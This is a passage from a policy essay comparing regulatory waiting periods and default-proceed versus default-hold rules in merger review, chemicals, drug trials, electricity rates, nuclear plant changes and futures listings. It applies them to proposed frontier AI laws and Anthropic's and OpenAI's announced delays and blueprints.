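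A second-request case commonly takes most of a year from the announcement of the deal to the outcome. The law firm Akin notes in a report on the length of these cases that precise figures are hard to get because the agencies publicize relatively few outcomes. Akin finds that reviews are getting shorter in 2026 and credits the Trump administration's promise to streamline them. The Justice Department has since announced a return to "targeted" second requests, which should shorten reviews further. The agencies can shorten reviews without any change to the periods in the Act because they decide how much information to request.

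These long cases add little to the average wait because they are rare. If 97.9% of filers wait 30 days and the other 2.1% wait 330, the average is about 36 days. A fixed window long enough for a thorough investigation would make every filer wait as long as the 2.1%.

### Why companies give the agency more time

Merging companies often choose to give the agency more time. A buyer that expects a second request can withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days, which starts a new 30-day review period. Lawyers call this *pull-and-refile*, and the FTC allows it once per deal without a new fee, as long as the terms have not materially changed. The buyer accepts a month's delay in the hope of avoiding an investigation that could last many more months and cost millions of dollars in legal work and document searches.

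Companies that get a second request often sign a *timing agreement*, a promise not to close the deal for a set time after they comply, usually 60 to 90 days instead of the statutory 30. This gives the agency time to prepare a possible court case and the companies time to argue their side and offer concessions. If the companies refused, the agency might sue while it still had doubts.

A slow case could run like this:

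1. Day 0: the companies file.
2. Day 30: the buyer withdraws its filing, and it refiles on day 32.
3. Day 62: the agency issues a second request.
4. Day 212: both companies have complied, after 150 days of work.
5. Day 272: a 60-day timing agreement ends, and the companies may close.

That is about nine months, although the law is known for its 30-day wait. The companies voluntarily gave the agency 62 of those days, 32 by refiling and 30 by signing a timing agreement that lengthened the period after compliance.

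The agencies want the time because they can't block a merger themselves and have to persuade a federal judge to issue an injunction. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences's plan to buy JenaValve, a rival developer of heart valves, and the companies abandoned the deal after a federal court issued an injunction. The FTC also sued to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. It lost, but the lawsuit had already led the companies to sell off part of a competing business.

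Most disputes never get that far. The two agencies took action against 18 deals in fiscal 2025 and began by suing in only five of them. In the other 13, the companies settled, restructured the deal or dropped it. The threat of a lawsuit was enough, but it was credible only because the agencies had time to build a case.

An AI regulator that could object by its own order would need less preparation, because it would not have to be ready to go before a judge on the day the window closed. Developers might still offer it extra weeks if they expected an objection otherwise. Such offers can be sensible, but if they are not disclosed, the official deadline will mislead outsiders about how long reviews take. A rule could require the regulator to publish how many days each review took, from first filing to final outcome, including any time between withdrawal and refiling.

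### Two-phase clocks elsewhere

The European Commission reviews large mergers in two phases. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, also uses two phases when it examines foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks.

| System | First phase | Second phase | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | 30 days | 30 days after both companies comply with the second request | Time spent complying, pull-and-refile, timing agreements |
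| EU merger control | 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies or a member state asks to take the case | 90 working days, up to 125 with extensions | Talks before filing; a clock stop if companies withhold information the Commission has formally demanded |
| US foreign-investment review | 45 days | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances and 15 for a presidential decision | Withdrawing and refiling |

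Much of the European review happens before the clock starts. Companies usually talk to the Commission for weeks or months before they file, partly because it can reject a filing as incomplete. Officials may therefore know the case well by the time the 25 working days begin. The same would probably happen with AI, where developers already give government testers early access to some models. A regulator could use those talks to finish faster, but the deadline wouldn't limit how long they last, so it would give a developer in a hurry less protection from delay.

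All three systems use a short first phase for every case and a longer second phase for those that need it, but the share that reaches the second phase varies widely. The Commission and the American agencies open a second phase for only a few percent of mergers, while CFIUS moved more than half of its full notices to the second phase in both 2022 and 2023. One reason is that companies with simple cases can file a short declaration instead, which the committee assesses in 30 days. Another is that the remaining deals often involve sensitive technology, and several departments need to examine them.

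Notices of frontier AI models would probably be more like the CFIUS cases than the merger filings. A merger agency receives about 2,000 filings a year, most of them plainly harmless, whereas a rule limited to the frontier might produce a few dozen, few of which a regulator could clear quickly. If half of them needed a 90-day second phase after the 30-day first phase, the average wait would be 75 days, about twice the average in the merger example. A two-phase clock would still spare some developers a long wait, but extensions would probably be more common than second requests are in merger review.

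### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period with a different purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and described steps Anthropic was already taking. Under one of these, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the model during those 14 days, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay (Parekh, 2026).

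Merger agencies treat delay as an unwanted side effect of reviewing deals, so they can end the wait as soon as they have seen enough. Amodei wants the delay itself, to slow recursive self-improvement. Ending the wait early would defeat that purpose even if the model passed every test.

Amodei suggests that the law require a much longer wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", for models with "significantly greater capabilities" (passage quoted in full in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, which is a much stronger power than the merger agencies have. If the law set no upper limit, the agency could keep a model out of AI research for as long as it liked, and the proposal would come close to a default-hold.

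In his essay, Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step", and the company may lengthen the period later, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. He justifies starting so low by arguing that even a limited delay keeps a new model from going straight to work on its successor, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Parekh adds that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

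Häggström finds the offer so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless". He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control and that no progress happens during the waits. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days, less than three months. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about 12 to 18 months, but Amodei is not willing to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

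The 14-day wait may slow research less than Häggström suggests, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. The Straits Times cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the old model makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast, the new model speeds up research by a factor of only 1.25 over the old one (2 divided by 1.6). Researchers would then lose 3.5 days of work at the old model's pace by waiting 14 days, and about 22 days by waiting 90.

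It is also unclear when the 14 days begin, since engineers may already be using unfinished versions of the model. Anthropic decides when training has ended and which models advance the frontier. A legally required wait would need a recorded start date and would have to cover unfinished versions.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better *alignment*, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

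The training delay has no fixed end date. Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, so training stays on hold until the company approves its own work. This delay is separate from two others Amodei described, a pause in the general release of new frontier models and a limit on staff use of one model while testing continued. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the three as one and describes the six weeks as a delay to a release.

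Anthropic has not announced any outside body that must be notified when either wait begins or that can object when it ends. It has outside evaluators on site, including METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with what CyberScoop calls "employee-like access". Anthropic says their job is to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures of the pace of development. They may well see whether the company keeps its promise, but that gives them no power to extend the wait. According to Parekh's summary, the law Amodei proposes would go much further by letting government or licensed testers block both releases and internal training.

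Evaluators are also limited in what they can tell the public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Under terms like these, the public could learn from METR that Anthropic had kept to the 14 days, but might not be able to see the evidence.

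One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pretraining delay was real. The reader suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. The company's computing records would be better evidence. Dean and Larsen say the logging system they propose could also verify waits before a new model's internal use. Entries for internal use would point to any AI research jobs the model had launched, so an auditor could search the entries from the 14 days for the new model's name.

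The auditor would then have to sort permitted safety work from forbidden capabilities research. Anthropic's promise covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so the test is the researcher's purpose. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. For example, a project that used the new model to find flaws in training data could be allowed under Anthropic's wording but count as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's definition.

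## What happens when the regulator is silent

If the regulator neither approves nor objects before the window ends, the rule's default determines whether the developer may proceed. The choice between default-proceed and default-hold matters most when the regulator is overloaded, because more windows then end before the review is finished.

The usual argument for default-proceed is that a company shouldn't be held up because a government office is slow. The company can plan around a known date, and officials who want to stop a release have to give a written reason. The argument for default-hold is that the developer knows most about the model and gains most from releasing it, so it should have to show that release is safe. Under this rule, the public doesn't bear the risk if a reviewer runs late.

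### A simple model of the two defaults

Suppose a window has ended in silence. Let *q* be the chance that the step is dangerous, *H* the harm if it is, and *D* the cost of holding back a safe step. Default-proceed does damage only if the step is dangerous, and default-hold only if it is safe, so the expected losses are

default-proceed: *qH*

default-hold: (1 − *q*)*D*

Set *H* at 1,000 and *D* at 1, so that a dangerous release does a thousand times as much damage as a needless hold.

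| Chance of danger (*q*) | Loss under default-proceed | Loss under default-hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | about 1 |

The losses are equal when *q* = *D*/(*D* + *H*), which here is just under 0.1%. Holding by default is better when *q* is above that point, and proceeding by default is better when it is below. Two people can accept the model and still disagree about a frontier release, because one puts the probability of danger at 1% and the other at 0.01%, and nobody can yet measure it well enough to settle the disagreement.

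In these formulas, *q* is the chance that a step is dangerous given that the regulator stayed silent, which may be much lower than the chance on the day of filing. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 filings are dangerous, and a finished review catches 90% of those and never objects to a safe step. If the regulator finishes every review, 10 dangerous steps remain among the 9,910 that draw no objection, so *q* is about 0.1% and the two defaults have nearly the same expected loss. If the regulator never opens the files, all 100 dangerous steps remain, so *q* is still 1% and the expected loss under default-proceed is ten times that under the other default.

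The better default depends on why the regulator was silent. A law could account for this by letting the developer proceed once the regulator certifies that it has finished testing, and extending the waiting period if no certificate arrives.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats both kinds of error as final. In practice, a mistaken hold ends when the regulator responds, but a mistaken release of downloadable weights is permanent, which strengthens the case for default-hold for such releases.

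But *D*, the loss from waiting, also grows with time. If each day adds 0.02, *D* reaches 1 after 50 days and 7.3 after a year, which raises the break-even chance of danger from 0.1% to about 0.7%. A default hold with no end date can therefore be a bad rule even for fairly risky steps. *D* also includes any harm from the older product that stays in use meanwhile, such as a model with weaker safeguards than the one on hold.

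Developers can overwhelm the regulator by filing more notices than it can review. Suppose it can finish ten thorough reviews a month and receives forty notices, most of them for minor updates. Under default-proceed, thirty steps a month go ahead unreviewed, and a developer with a doubtful model has a reason to file when the regulator is busy. Under default-hold, the excess notices form a queue, and a large developer can delay a small rival just by filing often. Filing fees or a cap on each company's open notices would help with both problems.

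Officials can also stay silent on purpose. An official can let a controversial model through under default-proceed without signing anything, or block a product under default-hold without giving reasons for a court to examine.

Sometimes the filer wants the silence as much as the regulator does. Under the US Clean Water Act, a state can refuse or put conditions on a federal dam license, but it loses that power if it doesn't act within a year. PacifiCorp, which owned hydroelectric dams on the Klamath River, agreed with California and Oregon to withdraw and resubmit its request for their approval every year to restart the deadline. The dams ran on temporary licenses for more than a decade. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, was not part of the deal and sued. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* that the states had lost their power over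 the license. The model includes only a regulator and a filer, who were both content to wait in this case, and leaves out third parties like the Tribe.

### OpenAI's blueprint for missed deadlines

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published on June 2, 2026, takes default-proceed further than most, because CAISI could not block a release even after finishing its mandatory evaluation. CAISI would test the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

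Under OpenAI's proposal, the law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel," or because of other constraints, the developer could deploy "without penalty." OpenAI lists constraints on CAISI's side but doesn't discuss delays that the developer causes, such as by giving testers access late. A statute would need to cover those delays, or a developer could benefit from answering testers' questions slowly.

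Even with a finished evaluation, it is unclear what should happen if CAISI or the company's own tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to deploy, as Shakeel Hashim pointed out in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The blueprint calls for appropriate safeguards and enforceable consequences, but it doesn't connect them to such a result.

The Institute for Security and Technology calls the deadline clause "the soundness crux of the document". It objects that the regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest", since the model ships because the regulator was too busy to test it. Disclosure and liability would remain, but the institute thinks these are workable only for most risks and not for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. It suggests either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or replacing the automatic approval with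 a time-limited extension.

In the model, whether such an extension is worthwhile depends on how likely the AI is to be dangerous. Suppose each day of delay causes a loss of 0.02, so 30 more days cause a loss of 0.6, and the extension gives CAISI an even chance of catching a dangerous model it would otherwise have missed. The extension avoids an expected loss of 5 if the chance of danger is 1%, but only 0.05 if the chance is 0.01%, which is less than the loss from the delay. The even chance is the doubtful assumption, because it depends on why the agency is late. An agency that is late because two large models arrived in the same week can catch up in a month, but one that always receives more models than it can test will be just as far behind when the extension ends.

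One good argument for OpenAI's design, which the institute makes, is that it keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and the public. The institute considers this a legitimate liberal value. Under default-hold, an administration that disliked a company could keep its model off the market by doing nothing. OpenAI also wants the mandate to begin only after CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, so missed deadlines should be uncommon if Congress follows that order. Outside researchers could also test the model in the meantime.

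A missed deadline also does less damage under this plan than under a stronger one. Suppose a finished evaluation finds 90% of dangerous models, and developers fix or withdraw the model in 70% of those cases. The evaluation then prevents 63% of the expected harm, and that benefit is lost if CAISI stays silent. A regulator with the power to block those models would prevent 90%, so its silence would lose more. The loss is smaller under this plan only because a finished evaluation prevents less harm.

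Another part of the blueprint would give developers some reason to want the evaluation finished. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier models on government systems unless the models have had a recognized safety evaluation. If the evaluation deadline was missed, a company could by default release its model and sell it to other customers, but federal sales might have to wait unless another recognized evaluator had already tested it.

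OpenAI restated its position in July without discussing missed deadlines again. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that CAISI could help shift the emphasis from accountability after harm to prevention. It is hard to see how an evaluator that can't stop a release could do this unless developers nearly always follow its advice.

### Approval before release

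Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a framework that takes a different approach. As the Institute for Security and Technology describes it, the government would test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and could block or reverse deployments that fail.

Senator Adam Schiff went further with the MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, and consider it in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress makes a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company held to a limited preview at the government's request until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Such an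 informal request sets no deadline, so the regulator can stay silent indefinitely.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organizations for testing. This could save the regulator a lot of work. But a developer could then be delayed by either the verifier or the regulator, and it could replace only the verifier with a faster one.

An approval requirement normally means default-hold, so the developer must wait until the agency acts. Some approval laws reverse this with a *deemed approval* clause, which treats an application as granted if the agency misses its deadline. Under a licensing law with such a clause, the developer could proceed if the agency didn't respond, as under OpenAI's blueprint. How strict the MONITOR Act is in practice would therefore depend on what happens when the agency misses a deadline, not only on whether the Act requires approval.

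In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to guard against frontier models that could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It also had sections on cybersecurity standards for developers and on penalties. It lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

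A more sweeping proposal applies to development itself. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the Ban Superintelligence Act would make labs obtain a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before working on "advanced" AI. The department would define "advanced" and could move the threshold as technology progressed. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison. With powers that broad, the department could stop the field by never answering applications, without announcing a ban.

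Scholars call schemes of this kind *approval regulation*. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define it as a government license that a developer can get only after running required experiments. This requirement distinguishes it from an ordinary permit. The aviation-style proposal in *Certified Safe* is also a form of approval regulation.

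Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's approach would transfer easily to AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a model changes with every update and every tool its users attach to it. Several companies may share responsibility for the finished system, and the harm can spread beyond the people who chose to use it. They also stress that nobody knows the range of possible harms from AI, let alone their probabilities. This uncertainty weakens the case for both defaults, since each side has to guess at *q* and *H*. They suggest that governments learn from lighter rules and better tests first.

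### Chemicals before and after 2016

Congress once switched a large American program from default-proceed to something close to default-hold. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend this period to 180 days. If it took no action by the end of the period, the company could start production.

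The Act did not require companies to test a chemical before filing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that most notices contained no test data and only about 15% included health or safety tests. The EPA's scientists mostly had to predict toxicity by comparing the new chemical with known ones of similar structure.

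Companies had a reason to send so little test data, since testing costs money and a bad result could give the EPA grounds to act, while a notice with no results could pass after 90 days. The EPA could demand tests only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or would reach people in large amounts, which was difficult without test results.

Still, GAO found that the EPA's reviews under the old system had led to some action to reduce risk for more than 3,500 of about 32,000 new chemicals, or roughly 11%. The default was also not the only reason filings were thin, since a law can treat silence as approval and still reject any notice that lacks required tests.

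In 2016 Congress rewrote this part of the Act. It kept the 90-day deadline, but a company can no longer begin production just because the deadline passes without a response. The EPA must first make a finding on each new chemical. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can proceed. If it finds that the chemical does present such a risk, or that it has too little information to judge, it must impose restrictions.

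From 2017 through 2022, the EPA finished fewer than 10% of its reviews of new-chemical notices within the 90-day deadline, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). In May 2025, the EPA counted more than 504 new chemicals whose reviews had run past the legal limit. GAO partly blamed poor workforce planning, so a better-run agency would presumably have missed fewer deadlines under the same law.

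If the EPA is late, Congress requires it to refund the company's filing fee, unless the company withheld information, and the agency still has to finish the review. Under a 2024 rule, the fee for most companies is $37,000. That refund hardly compensates a manufacturer that has lost a year of sales, and it takes money from an agency that is already behind.

Companies also often agree to pause the review period while they supply more data or negotiate restrictions, much as merging companies sign timing agreements. Some of the waiting is therefore voluntary, though a company that can't start without a finding has little choice.

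The record doesn't show that the switch was a mistake, because illness from a chemical can take decades to appear, which makes the harm the new system prevented much harder to count than the delays. But AI legislators should expect similar delays if they change the default without changing the agency. The new rule moved the burden of an overworked agency from people exposed to badly reviewed chemicals to companies waiting for a review. Those companies complain loudly, which at least gives Congress a reason to fix the agency.

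### Drug trials that start on day 30

The FDA has worked under both defaults, and under the older one it narrowly kept thalidomide off the American market. In September 1960 Merrell applied to sell the drug, which was already a popular sedative in Europe. The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to act. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and told the company that its application was incomplete. Each time Merrell sent more material, another 60 days began and Kelsey had to respond again. This continued until late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

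Default-proceed worked there because one reviewer kept meeting the deadlines under heavy pressure from the company. Congress did not want to depend on that again, so the 1962 amendments required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug before it could go on sale.

The FDA nevertheless uses default-proceed for an earlier step. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an *investigational new drug application* with its animal test results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a *clinical hold*. The grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk to the volunteers, and the FDA can also impose one solely because it has too little information to judge the risk.

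The agency uses this power fairly often. In *Investigational New Drug applications*, Lapteva and Pariser (2016), two FDA researchers, examined about 1,400 applications from a single year and found that the FDA had put about 9% on hold. That is more than four times the share of merger filings that drew a second request in fiscal 2025. Silence after 30 days probably carries some information, since reviewers are evidently reading the applications if they put that many on hold.

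After a hold, the FDA's silence no longer allows the trial to begin. The company answers the FDA's concerns, and the agency is supposed to reply within 30 days, but the trial can't start until the FDA says so. This combination is sensible because a filing gets the benefit of the doubt only until reviewers find it dangerous or deficient.

Letting a clinical trial start without a reply from the FDA is tolerable mainly because early trials are small. One may involve a few dozen people under medical supervision. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and the FDA can put it on hold at any time after it starts. Sale to millions of patients still needs full approval.

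Approval doesn't remove the danger of a first trial. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure within hours of receiving an experimental antibody called TGN1412, in a trial the British regulator had expressly authorized. Staff dosed the men minutes apart, so they couldn't see the first man's reaction in time to spare the others. The small number of people in the trial limited the harm.

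An AI rule could follow the same pattern. If the regulator stayed silent, a developer might be allowed to offer its model to a few hundred vetted users on its own servers, but would need approval before general release. The developer would get feedback during the longer review. This approach wouldn't work for downloadable weights, because any of the users could copy them, and it wouldn't restrict what the model does inside the company.

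### A deadlock over electricity prices

Electricity regulation shows what courts can do when a regulator decides by staying silent. Under the Federal Power Act, a utility or grid operator must normally give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) 60 days' notice of a change in its rates or the rules that set them. The change takes effect when the 60 days end unless the commission rejects or suspends it.

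FERC can suspend a rate for up to five months while it investigates. After that the company may charge the new rate, but the commission can order refunds if it later finds the rate unfair. A refund can largely repair an overcharge but few other regulatory harms, so letting a company proceed by default is less risky with rates than with a dangerous model.

A regulator's silence can still be expensive. In 2014 the New England grid operator filed the results of an auction that would cost consumers about $3 billion. FERC had only four commissioners at the time, who split two to two, and the prices took effect without an order. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, but in 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington held that it had nothing to review because a deadlocked commission had not acted, so consumers could not appeal.

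Congress closed this gap in 2018. When a filing takes effect because the commissioners are deadlocked or lack a quorum, the law now treats this as an order accepting the filing, and opponents can challenge that order. Each commissioner must also explain their views in writing on the record.

The amendment got its main test in 2021. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants for promising to be available in future years. Its minimum offer price rule set a minimum bid for plants with state subsidies, many of them wind, solar and nuclear. That minimum could price those plants out of the auction. On July 30 PJM filed a much narrower version of the rule.

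FERC again had four commissioners. They split two to two on the change, and it took effect on September 29. Under default-proceed, PJM needed only two votes because they were enough to deny its opponents a majority, whereas under default-hold the same tie would have kept the old rule in place. The default decides ties on any commission with an even number of members, so legislators who set up an AI commission would be deciding in advance how its ties are resolved.

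Power producers challenged the result, and a federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld it in December 2023 in *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC*. The judges applied the deferential standard they use for ordinary FERC orders, which they could do because the two commissioners who had supported the change had explained their reasons in a statement. Without the 2018 amendment, the judges would probably have had to dismiss the case, as the court in Washington had dismissed an earlier one.

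An AI law could adopt this rule and extend it to simple neglect. FERC's version covers only deadlocks and missing quorums, where the officials have at least studied the case. If a model is allowed through because the regulator didn't respond in time, the law could require the regulator to publish a short statement of which tests it finished, which it didn't, and why it missed the deadline. Anyone challenging the release could then show that statement to a court.

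## Lighter review for routine changes, deeper review for risky ones

The default matters less if fewer filings need a full review. Most changes to a model already on sale are small, and a developer may make several in a week. Reviewing each one thoroughly would tie up a regulator's few expert testers, who would rarely find anything, and would delay security fixes along with everything else. Rules therefore sort changes into review tiers.

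Tiered review is difficult because someone has to choose the tier before anyone has reviewed the change. The company usually chooses, since it knows the change best, but it also saves the most time if the change counts as routine. Too much caution leads to an unnecessary filing, while too little may mean the regulator hears nothing until something goes wrong.

American nuclear plants, futures exchanges and makers of medical devices have worked under rules like this for decades.

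### Eight criteria for changing a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant runs under a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The license is based on a *safety analysis report*, which describes the plant and shows how it would withstand specified accidents. Since 1962, a rule called 50.59 has let operators make some changes to the plant without asking the NRC first.

The operator begins by screening the change. If it doesn't affect what any part of the plant is designed to do, how the plant does it, or the analysis showing that it will work, the operator can go ahead. Otherwise the operator has to write an evaluation against eight criteria. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, it needs the NRC's approval, in the form of a license amendment, if the change would:

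1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. make a different type of accident possible
6. make a malfunction with a different result possible
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material
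8. depart from the report's methods of calculating safety

It also needs approval to change the operating limits written into its license. If none of this applies, the operator makes the change, keeps the written evaluation, and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

The criterion on methods is less obvious than the others, but it closes a large loophole. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) explains that without it, an operator could revise its analysis and then find that a later change passes under the revised version. An AI developer could do the same by switching to an easier test just before measuring a new model.

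Reactor operators make so many changes that some sorting is unavoidable. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), operators do about 475 screenings per reactor each year, and only about five of these, or one in a hundred, lead to a full evaluation. Screenings and full evaluations together total roughly 49,000 a year across the country.

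The rule was stricter before 1999, when an operator needed approval for any change that might increase the probability of an accident, however slightly. Operators spent a lot of money documenting insignificant changes and dropped some beneficial ones to avoid the amendment process. A sorting rule that is too strict can therefore make a plant less safe.

In 1999 the NRC began to allow minimal increases, and for radiation doses it put a number on "minimal". An operator may use up a tenth of the margin that remains between the calculated dose and the legal limit:

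allowed increase = 0.1 × (limit − current dose)

In one of the NRC's examples, a change to a ventilation system raises the radiation dose that control-room staff would receive in an accident from 4 to 4.5 rem. The limit is 5 rem, so the allowed increase is only 0.1 and the operator needs approval, even though the new dose is within the limit. In another example, a dose outside the plant rises from 25 to 29 rem against a limit of 300. The allowed increase is 27.5, so the operator can proceed without approval. For some accidents, the NRC also requires review if the total dose would exceed a set level below the limit.

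### The steam generators at San Onofre

In 2004 Southern California Edison ordered four new steam generators for its San Onofre plant, for a project expected to cost about $680 million. A steam generator carries hot water from the reactor through thousands of thin tubes, which heat a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbines. The tubes also contain the radioactive water from the reactor. The new units were as tall as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed nearly 24 tons more.

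Edison concluded that it could replace the generators under 50.59 and would need NRC approval only for some related changes to its operating limits. This was normal, as 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under the rule since 1989, and only six replacements had followed a license amendment. In 2009 an NRC team looked at Edison's evaluation as one of 35 items in a routine inspection and found nothing wrong.

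On January 31, 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after 11 months of operation. Inspectors found that tubes had been wearing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. Nobody was hurt, but neither reactor ran again, and Edison closed the plant in June 2013.

People inside the NRC disagreed about whether a full review would have prevented this. A former deputy head of the regional office told the Inspector General that Edison should have asked for an amendment, and that the NRC would not have approved the design. But *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), written by senior NRC staff, concluded that the rule had no bearing on the cause. A design error meant that conditions inside the generators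 were harsher than expected. Nobody had recognized the error when Edison did its evaluation, and 50.59 is not meant to check designs. Later that year, the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* found that Edison's conclusion that it needed no amendment was consistent with the rule.

Both views can be right. Edison could answer the eight questions correctly from its calculations and still reach the wrong tier, because the calculations were wrong. The same could happen to an honest AI developer that underestimates how well its new model can hack. This is a strong argument for outside review even if companies never cheat, though NRC reviewers might have missed the error too.

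The Inspector General also found that records were poorly kept. The replacement had changed at least 14 calculation methods that Edison's screening didn't mention. Regional staff noticed that the safety report omitted 25 years of changes to the steam generators. The NRC expected its project managers to review updates to these reports within 90 days. Of the 21 most recent updates that the Inspector General checked, they had reviewed five on time and nine over a year after receipt. Two managers said the reviews were a low priority. Operators sort each change by comparing it with the report, and that comparison is of little use if the report is out of date.

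The NRC kept the rule and improved its training and guidance, but in July 2026 it proposed loosening it. Under the proposal, operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal, and those with an approved program for checking their models could make method changes that now need NRC review, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

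### Exchanges that certify their own products

Futures exchanges also do their own sorting, and much faster. Since 2000, an American exchange has been able to list a new contract by certifying that the contract complies with the law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, requires the exchange to file the contract's terms and the certification by the close of business on the day before trading starts, according to its *Self-Certification Filing Procedures*.

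Changes to an exchange's rules normally take effect after 10 business days. The CFTC can stay a rule for up to 90 more days if it raises novel or complex issues, is badly explained or may break the law. After the stay, the rule takes effect unless the CFTC objects. An exchange that wants more certainty can instead ask the CFTC to approve a product, and the CFTC has 45 days to decide, or 90 if the product is novel or complex.

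This works well for a wheat contract with a new delivery point. It worked less smoothly in December 2017, when two Chicago exchanges, CME and Cboe, certified the first large bitcoin futures. CFTC staff had talked with them for weeks beforehand and persuaded them to demand larger deposits from traders, so the review lasted much longer than the official one day. But the brokers who would have to cover losses if a trader defaulted complained that nobody had consulted them. The law let the exchanges treat a new kind of risk like an ordinary listing, so the extra scrutiny depended on their cooperation.

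Event contracts caused a longer dispute. In June 2023 the exchange Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control Congress. The CFTC can review event contracts that involve gaming or certain other activities, and after 90 days it banned these. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal judge ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. The CFTC could ban the contracts on this ground only if they involved one of the listed activities, so the dispute was about how to classify them. Kalshi started certifying contracts on sports results in January 2025. The CFTC didn't stop them, and several states accused the company of running unlicensed gambling.

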